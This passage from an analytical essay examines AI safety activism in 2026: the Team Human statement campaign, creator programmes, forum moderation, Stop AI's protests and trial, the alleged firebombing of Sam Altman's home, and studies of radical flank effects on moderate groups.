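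A songwriting contest run by the Center for AI Safety offers a rough comparison, since its entrants hadn't spent a month at Lighthaven. The contest asked for songs about life with AI and offered $25,000 in prizes. According to the Center, the winning song was about what humanity loses, creatively and environmentally, when machines make art. The second-place song was about handing over more and more of one's life to AI, and only the third was about building something people can no longer control. The contest's publicity had suggested subjects like falling in love with a chatbot, and judges chose the winners, so the results are only weak evidence that people asked for their own feelings about AI don't necessarily bring up extinction.

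The organisers could learn more by comparing what participants posted before, during and after the programme, or by tracking applicants they turned down. They had not yet done a full review when Ford wrote, but were already inviting applications for the next programme.

CJ the X thought the organisers hadn't given up enough control. The programme offered no moral argument that a left-wing or conservative audience would recognise, so CJ expected it to reach only people who already agreed with its founders. Ford thought most people resent Silicon Valley for intruding on their lives without asking, and largely see the rationalists as part of it. The opera singer told Ford that she sensed an "automatic ick" when AI came up among friends who weren't interested in it. She had felt it herself at the San Francisco protest, and thought it made the campaigners easy to mock.

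Opponents mocked them. The investor Marc Andreessen described the scene around the programme as a "Berkeley lifestyle grift" that ran on dark money, a couple of weeks after his own firm had finished running a bootcamp for creators. When Ford asked participants whether they were manufacturing a grassroots movement, most shrugged, and one agreed that the programme fitted the technical definition. Fernandez said the programme had no public relations or human resources department. Some people at one party volunteered to be waterboarded, and he said the organisers learned about it only afterwards. A story like that could probably embarrass MIRI more than letting creators post whatever they liked.

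### Team Human and its shared statement

Team Human, a campaign launched on 3 October 2026, let creators speak in their own words but gave their followers a fixed statement to sign. It began with more than 60 creators, according to the Center for AI Safety, which supports the campaign. Many made videos about why they had joined, then asked viewers to sign the 24-word statement, which warns that AI is advancing faster than people's ability to control it and calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The 2023 statement on extinction risk, which is two words shorter, made no such demand.

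The creators' reasons vary widely. On Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, the maker of the channel Joseph's Machines cites the attack on Hugging Face. Lindsay Nikole says she signed to protect the environment, and worries about critical thinking and creativity. Jenny Hoyos wants to fight misinformation. The page lists scams, deepfakes, artists competing with copies of themselves, surveillance, killer robots and extinction, and states that the campaign has one demand, to slow down AI.

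This is close to the big tent that Yudkowsky and Soares recommend, in which people make one demand for many reasons. The usual objection to conflationary alliances also applies. A treaty that slowed the most powerful models would do little about misinformation from the models people already use, so most of the problem Hoyos describes could remain even if she got the slowdown.

The campaign's demands are also more complicated than its slogan. Its plan includes tracking specialised chips, restricting when and how companies build new systems, and creating an international watchdog like the one for nuclear energy. The campaign also links to two other texts, and Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026) points out that these ask for different things. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a conditional ban, while *Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,386 AI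 company employees had signed by 6 October, asks the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI down. Someone who signs Team Human's statement has endorsed the slowdown but not necessarily the ban.

| | Plz Don't Kill Us | Team Human |
|---|---|---|
| Creators | Nearly 60, many of them beginners | More than 60, many of them famous |
| What the organisers fixed | One video a day | The statement and the demand |
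| What creators chose | The subject, and whether to mention AI | Their reasons and their own videos |
| What viewers were asked to do | Nothing in particular | Sign the statement |
| Best-known figure | More than 6 million views for one AI video | More than 300 million combined subscribers |

Diario TI notes that the campaign's stated reach of 300 million counts neither signatures nor separate people, since one person can subscribe to many channels. The total also depends heavily on a few creators. Mark Rober has 83.1 million subscribers, more than a quarter of the total, and together with Kurzgesagt, Rebecca Zamolo, Preston and The Infographics Show he accounts for about 165 million, or 55%.

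The number of signatures would be a better measure, but the Center for AI Safety's press release from five days after the launch doesn't include it. If one subscription in 10,000 led to a signature, the campaign would have 30,000 signatures, roughly as many as the 2023 pause letter. One in 1,000 would give 300,000. Reaching a million, the target of Ekō's petition for the Pro-Human AI Declaration, would take one in 300.

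The Center for AI Safety promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels that autumn. Signers also give a postal code so the campaign can send each signature to the right representative. If all 30,000 signers in the lowest of those cases were American and spread evenly over the 435 House districts, each member would get about 69 names, or about 690 with 300,000 signers. The real numbers would be lower because many of the creators' followers live outside the United States.

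Team Human was fairly open about its founders and money. It named Mario Joos, Oliver Gilpin and Drew Spartz as its founders and said that creators received nothing for signing. It also disclosed that the Center for AI Safety separately sponsors some videos about AI safety, which creators have to label. Critics therefore have less to uncover than they did at Humans First, though viewers may not care much whether a creator was paid for signing or for a video.

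### Views, newsletters and political action

A critic on an AI safety forum argued that neither highly produced channels nor mass training programmes were built to end in a political request. The YouTube channel AI in Context gets millions of views but, according to the critic, concentrates on turning viewers into newsletter subscribers. Plz Don't Kill Us had a similar gap. When Ford asked keltan what success would look like, keltan said he hoped the programme would get more views per dollar than advertising.

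Watching a video takes almost no effort and gives a politician no reason to act. Newsletters and videos can help a campaign more gradually, though. Someone who subscribes this year may volunteer the next, and a politician's staff may be among the viewers. But unless a campaign tracks what viewers do afterwards, it can defend any video on these grounds.

The available figures measure other steps on the way to influence. lgonza estimates that ControlAI's online tools produced at best about one parliamentary supporter per thousand emails. PauseAI's sign-ups quadrupled after alarming news about uncontrolled AI agents in August and September, according to srednja.hr's *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji*, a Croatian account of reporting by the Guardian. People do act on what they see online, but a string of dramatic events apparently caused this increase. The effect of Team Human's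 videos would be hard to separate from that of those events, because the campaign started only a few weeks later.

80,000 Hours favours messages that take the sender more effort. It cites surveys in which over 90% of American congressional staff said that a visit or a personalised email from a constituent would help sway an undecided member. Form letters count for much less, and politicians will probably discount them further as AI makes them easier to produce. The surveys record staff opinions about influence, not how members later voted, though staff do read the letters.

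The advice is that constituents should use their own words, explain how AI affects them and finish with one specific request. People who fear extinction should say so directly, or the office may group them with everyone else who dislikes AI. By this standard, signing Team Human's statement is a weak signal, since everyone sends the same 24 words. The statement might work better as a list of people the campaign could later ask to call or visit, and its sign-up page does direct signers to other actions they can take.

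### Chat servers and forums

Volunteers who want to do more than sign often end up in an online community. PauseAI's began on Discord, where people could join before anyone knew much about them. Careful vetting would be difficult at busy times. Spending ten minutes vetting each of the 681 people who volunteered the week Jacob Coxon resigned would have taken one person about 113 hours, or nearly three weeks of full-time work.

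PauseAI mostly controls its message through its chapters, so its chat server can stay open without making every member a spokesperson. But a journalist can still quote an ordinary member, and readers may not know that the member doesn't speak for the group.

Arguments about wording in these communities can go on for a long time without an official answer, as one about "techbro" did in PauseAI UK's group chat. By contrast, Maxime Fournes announced PauseAI's decision to break with PauseAI US by email, and the online debate came afterwards.

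Members may not know the rules. The conduct policy for Plz Don't Kill Us discourages relationships between people with unequal power. Fernandez, who wrote it, told Ford that a community health lead enforced it, but he didn't name that person and declined to share the policy. Freeman's remedy for informal power was to let everyone see the rules. Because this policy is private, outsiders can't judge whether the organisers followed it.

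Forum discussion can also complicate a message. One member of an online discussion about AI safety counted nine emails on the subject in a week, averaging 2,699 words each, for a total of more than 24,000 words, or about two hours of reading. The member admired their quality but thought they were useless for people with only a few minutes to spare. The same person was angrier about the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and argued that the title could have started a public debate, but people in AI safety kept adding qualifications and alternative scenarios until the subject sounded complicated and probably less worrying than it had seemed.

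A warning can change in opposite directions depending on where people discuss it. Editors on TikTok cut it down to the most frightening few seconds, while careful forum members make it longer and less certain, and nobody has the authority to stop either group.

The angry member proposed frightening the public first and introducing the complications once people were paying attention. That might get more views, but many forum members added qualifications because they thought the plain version was wrong, or at least overconfident, and the plan would require them to keep quiet about that. Forum archives are also easy to search, so people could later discover that campaigners had been less sure among themselves than they sounded in public.

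## Stop AI, violence and the effect of radical groups on moderate ones

Groups that recruit through open chat servers and viral videos can be held responsible for the actions of people they have never met. ControlAI can dismiss an employee and PauseAI can take its name away from a chapter, but neither can control a stranger who shares their fears and acts alone. They have little more control over former members. Reporters and opponents may still treat all these people as one movement, so the moderate groups have good reason to care whether radicals help or harm them.

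### Stop AI and its blockades

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024. Both had been involved in PauseAI, but PauseAI forbids illegal protests, and they wanted to break the law nonviolently. "I kicked them out," Holly Elmore of PauseAI US told Goldman. Expelling them upheld the rule but ended any influence she had over what they did next.

Stop AI demands a permanent global ban on superintelligence. Its members argue that nobody could guarantee a superintelligent system's safety before building it. PauseAI, by contrast, would let development resume under binding safety standards. A Stop AI organiser said in a press release that PauseAI might seem radical to people in technology, but that the general public wouldn't find even a complete stop radical.

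On 22 February 2025, Stop AI activists chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and sat down outside. Police told them they could keep protesting from the pavement a few feet away. They refused to move, so officers cut the chain and cited them, according to IBTimes UK's *69-Year-Old AI Protester Jailed After Blocking OpenAI HQ*.

One of them, retired teacher Wynd Kaufmyn, became the first Stop AI member to stand trial in the city. She argued that she had to break the law to prevent a greater harm, and Stuart Russell, a well-known AI researcher at Berkeley, testified for her. NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail* reports that the jury rejected this "necessity" defence and convicted her of four misdemeanours. The judge later dismissed one of them on free speech grounds. She received a 14-day jail sentence, reduced to seven days by good-time credits, and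 began serving it on 14 August 2026.

Kaufmyn was probably the first person to serve a jail sentence for an anti-AI protest. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) calls her the first person "believed to be" jailed for one, but San Francisco's jail had already booked Reichstadter in December 2025 for allegedly breaking a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI.

The trial gave Stop AI publicity and a respected witness, but few visible new supporters. About 20 people came to the press conference where the group announced Kaufmyn's sentence. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* describes the group as loosely organised and says it had struggled to gain traction in San Francisco, even as public anger about AI grew. Kaufmyn must now stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She said the group had already begun to focus on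 City Hall instead, and that she was especially hopeful about Mandelman, the president of the board of supervisors, who once came to her divorce party. Lobbying a local politician is much closer to what PauseAI does.

Other people have taken up direct action. Four days before Kaufmyn went to jail, 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours until the authorities removed them (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*).

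### The threat of November 2025

In November 2025 a member of Stop AI's legal defence team served Sam Altman with a subpoena on stage in San Francisco, which made national headlines. Later that month OpenAI told employees at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that Kirchner was threatening to go to several of the company's offices to "murder people".

Kirchner had also allegedly assaulted Matthew Hall, one of Stop AI's leaders, during an argument in which Kirchner reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He then disappeared and was still missing in April 2026. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence after the lockdown. Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025, and five people now lead it together.

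A group as small as Stop AI could have done little more. It had a rule against violence, and its leaders upheld the rule when Kirchner, one of its founders, questioned it. But Kirchner had now left two organisations, and neither could enforce its rules on a former member. Stop AI also could not prevent the public from associating it with Kirchner.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters. Prosecutors' account of what he did and why is still an allegation.

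They say he travelled to California to kill Altman, threw the firebomb and fled, leaving an outside gate on fire. Less than an hour later, he allegedly reached OpenAI's headquarters about three miles away and threatened to burn it down (Associated Press, 2026). According to the federal complaint, as summarised in the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), police found him with kerosene and a document. The document allegedly called for killing AI executives and investors, listed names and addresses, and asked others to join him.

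Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in May to state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson. He also faces two federal charges, the more serious of which carries up to 20 years in prison. His public defender called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). In July she said he had been in acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment, as ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

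Two days after the firebombing, police arrested two more people over gunfire near Altman's home. Police released both during the investigation, and neither reportedly had any connection to Moreno-Gama. Fortune (2026) said it was unclear whether the shooting had targeted Altman.

### What the groups knew and what they did

Moreno-Gama had joined PauseAI's public Discord server about two years earlier under the name "Butlerian Jihadist", a reference to the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. He posted 34 messages, including one in December 2025 that read "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act."

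PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that none of the suspect's messages explicitly called for violence, but that moderators had warned him about one ambiguous message, which it doesn't identify. According to PauseAI, he never held a role, joined a campaign or came to an event. It banned him after the attack, and a moderator started deleting his messages, as usually happens with a ban. Colleagues stopped the deletion when they realised that investigators might need the messages.

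He had also tried Stop AI's online forum. The group says he introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Somebody told him firmly that it would, and he never posted there again.

| Group | Contact with the suspect, by its own account | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | 34 messages on its public server | Warned him once, and banned him after the attack |
| PauseAI US | None beyond PauseAI's server, which it doesn't run | Condemned the attack and restated its ban on violence |
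| Stop AI | An introduction and one question on its forum | Told him that talk of violence would get him banned |

The groups gave these accounts themselves, when they had strong reason to minimise the connection. If the accounts are accurate, both sets of moderators followed sensible rules, and the rules worked as far as they could. A ban on discussing violence keeps a forum from encouraging it, but it can also send away a person whom somebody ought to talk to. Still, a volunteer moderator could easily mistake one odd question for a joke.

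In its statement, PauseAI promised to keep moderating its server but announced no new rules. It had adopted the charter that tightened control over its chapters two weeks before the attack, not in response to it. Elmore told Goldman that her organisation vets volunteers and controls its messaging tightly so that nobody associates it with extreme views. She also pointed out that Moreno-Gama had posted on the international organisation's server, not in her group's channels. That distinction matters for deciding who was responsible, but the groups' shared name made it harder to see.

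PauseAI and Stop AI both argued that groups like theirs make violence less likely by giving frightened people something else to do, such as joining a march or a sit-in. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, said the attack made the group's nonviolent work "all the more important". The argument is plausible, but Moreno-Gama had found both groups and apparently didn't take up what either offered. One failure can't settle the question, because anyone PauseAI has steered away from violence would never appear in the news.

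### How critics used the connection

Some online commentators called Moreno-Gama a "PauseAI activist", which is false if PauseAI's account is right. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) reported that fear of extinction probably motivated the attacker, and added PauseAI's denial in an update two days later. Other commentators blamed Stop AI. Even the Future of Life Institute, which had no reported contact with him, published a condemnation the same day.

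Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, made a more careful accusation. She argued that if prominent people keep insisting that everyone is about to die, some anxious young listener may conclude that killing an executive is justified. She didn't claim that anyone in these groups had called for violence. Her argument doesn't depend on whether Moreno-Gama belonged to any group, so better vetting wouldn't answer it.

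Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thought it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of campaign groups. He distinguished people who want to destroy technology by force from those who want to regulate or pause it. He also warned against ignoring those who want regulation or a pause, because the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the nineteenth century, turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints.

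Weiss-Blatt is right that a frightening message can affect unstable people in unintended ways. But that is true of many warnings worth giving, such as those about climate change or nuclear war, and a group that sincerely expects extinction can hardly keep quiet about it. It can control what it tells people to do, though. PauseAI's best defence is that it has always paired its warning with suggestions for lawful action, and that its moderators objected when a message seemed to hint at anything else.

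### Two ways that radicals could affect moderates

A radical flank could help moderates by making them look reasonable in comparison, which psychologists call a contrast effect. Someone who has just read about activists padlocking an office may think better of activists who only write letters. A radical flank could also harm moderates through assimilation, when people who dislike the radicals come to dislike everyone who supports the same cause.

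The sociologist Herbert Haines, who coined the term "radical flank effect", studied donations to seven major civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970. He concluded that radical groups had helped moderate ones, according to Waging Nonviolence (2022). But with historical evidence like this, the cause can run the other way. Radicals may turn to extreme tactics because the moderates are already getting all the attention, which makes it look as if the extreme tactics caused the moderates' success.

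Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, avoided this problem by running two online experiments with 2,772 people in total. In the first, everyone read about two animal rights groups. The second group was the same for everybody and held peaceful demonstrations against factory farming. The first group varied in two ways:

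- Its agenda was either to improve conditions on farms or to end all human use of animal products.
- Its tactics were either peaceful marches and teach-ins, or blocking traffic and throwing animal blood and entrails over delivery trucks. Some of its more extreme members also advocated violence against farmers.

People supported the peaceful group slightly more if the other group had used radical tactics. Average support was 5.25 instead of 5.01. A second experiment, about the climate movement, found a rise from 69.3 to 73.2 on a different scale. The two results are almost the same size once they are put on a common scale:

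(5.25 − 5.01) / 1.70 ≈ 0.14 and (73.15 − 69.31) / 27.8 ≈ 0.14,

where the divisor is the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers varied. An effect of 0.14 is small. If you picked one person at random from each condition, the one who had read about radical tactics would be the stronger supporter of the moderates only about 54% of the time.

The radical groups lost much more support than the moderate groups gained. In the first experiment, radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them by 0.95 points, about four times the peaceful group's gain.

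A radical agenda, by contrast, made no clear difference to support for the moderates, so Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban may not by itself make PauseAI look sensible. In the first experiment, radical tactics raised support for the peaceful group by 0.42 points when the radicals wanted modest reforms, but by only 0.05 when they wanted to end all use of animals. The gap could be due to chance. If it is real, Stop AI's tactics may do little to raise support for PauseAI, because Stop AI combines them with a radical demand.

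### Just Stop Oil and the studies that disagree

*Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) studied how people respond to real protests in the news, which an experiment can't show. It surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted traffic on the M25, the motorway around London, in 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group that wasn't involved in the protests, rose from 50.4% to 53.7%, according to Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026). The fund raises money for climate campaigners, so it has an interest in such results.

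The increase was greatest among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil, as you would expect from a radical flank effect. But all of Britain could see the protests, so there was no comparison group, and growing interest in climate change might have led people both to notice Just Stop Oil and to warm to Friends of the Earth. The study also isn't fully independent of the earlier experiments, because Brent Simpson worked on both.

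A larger experiment found no benefit to moderates. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a preprint, tested four kinds of protest on a representative sample of 8,001 French people. The more extreme the protest, the less people supported the activists, the climate policies they wanted and the idea of joining the movement. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), Nylund and colleagues found that extreme tactics alienated people from the activists but did not find that they reduced support for the wider movement.

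| Study | Participants | Extreme protest | Effect beyond the radicals themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues | 2,772 people online | Property damage, blockades and some calls for violence | Small gain for a moderate group |
| Ostarek and colleagues | 1,415 people in Britain | Disruption of a motorway | Support for a moderate group up 3.3 percentage points |
| *Extreme Protest Tactics* | 8,001 people in France | Occupying offices, blocking transport and damaging infrastructure | No gain for a moderate group, and less support for climate policy |
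| Nylund and colleagues | 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain | Blockading and defacing property | No evidence of harm to the movement |

The studies agree that extreme tactics make the people who use them less popular, but disagree about how they affect everyone else. The French study should probably count for most on policy, because it was the largest and one of its protests, the occupation of an office building, resembles what campaigners have done at OpenAI. However, it is a preprint, and French people may be used to a different sort of protest.

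### Insulate Britain

A radical group might also help by drawing attention to a neglected subject, even if the group is unpopular. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab gave Transformer the example of Insulate Britain, whose members sat down on major roads to demand better home insulation. The public disliked the tactic, and the group said it hadn't achieved its goals. But Social Change Lab credits the protests with greatly raising the profile of insulation, after which more moderate groups won policy changes.

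Rogers also worked on the Just Stop Oil study, and her account of Insulate Britain depends on a judgement about what would have happened without the protests. Insulation was also an unusually easy cause for moderates to take over, because it saves households money and hardly anybody opposes it in principle. A permanent ban on superintelligence would cost some very rich companies a great deal, and they would fight any moderate group that tried to win a milder version.

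AI campaigners need publicity less than insulation campaigners did. By late 2026 AI was constantly in the news, mostly because of what AI companies and their systems had done. Direct action could still draw attention to the risk of extinction, which the public ranks low among its worries about AI.

### How far the findings apply to AI safety

Nearly all of this evidence is about disruption. The closest it comes to serious violence is a description of activists who advocated it, and none of the studies tested what happens after someone tries to burn down a person's house. Rogers told Transformer that violence in particular can bring down a whole movement. So the research offers some hope to moderate groups when more radical groups blockade offices, but very little when opponents are linking the moderates to an attempted murder.

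The benefit to moderates also depends on people telling the groups apart. This was easy in the experiments because people read a separate description of each group, one after the other. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that this format encourages people to contrast the groups, and that a movement's opponents may deliberately tie the moderates to the radicals, which could cancel or reverse the benefit. That is roughly what happened in April 2026 with PauseAI and Stop AI, which were easy to lump together because they have similar names, overlapping histories and the same fear.

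Groups that share a message may be easier to discredit together. Climate Matters' *Study of the month*, a University of Hamburg blog post, recommends that radicals and moderates emphasise shared messages so that moderates can use the attention radicals attract. This may suit groups that differ only in how disruptive they are. But after a violent attack, moderates need people to notice how they differ from radicals, and a shared vocabulary makes that harder. PauseAI's public ban on breaking the law helps distinguish it from Stop AI, because reporters can check the ban and Stop AI doesn't have one.

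The radical group's size matters too. Just Stop Oil became almost impossible to ignore in Britain, while Stop AI can gather about 20 people outside City Hall. Most people have never heard of Stop AI, so they can't compare PauseAI favourably with it. Politicians and their staff are more likely to know both groups, but these studies surveyed the public.

It is also unclear which groups count as moderate, since PauseAI is moderate next to Stop AI but radical next to a think tank that wants better audits. If radical groups make others look reasonable by contrast, PauseAI's marches might help ControlAI just as Stop AI's blockades might help PauseAI. If assimilation occurs instead, and people judge moderate groups by the radical ones, the think tank has the most respectability to lose, as Leicht feared.

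### Whether the attack changed anything

Measuring the effect of the April attack would require polls with the same questions about AI regulation, or about groups like PauseAI, from just before and just after it. The NBC News poll in which AI rated worse than ICE was about AI in general, so we can't use it to tell how the attack affected opinions of the people campaigning against AI.

Transformer's reporter found that people who worked on AI safety condemned the attack, while many outsiders joked about it or cheered. One Instagram user asked where to donate to the suspect's bail fund. These commenters aren't a representative sample, and those who enjoy seeing a billionaire frightened may have no interest in an international treaty. But their reaction makes it less obvious that the public turned against the whole cause, as moderate campaigners had feared.

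Politicians didn't visibly pull back either. Trump's allies signed the Humans First letter the month after the firebomb attack on Altman, and the draft of the Great American AI Act came out in June. Both efforts might have gone further without the attack, but the incidents at AI companies that summer would make any lasting effect of it very hard to detect.
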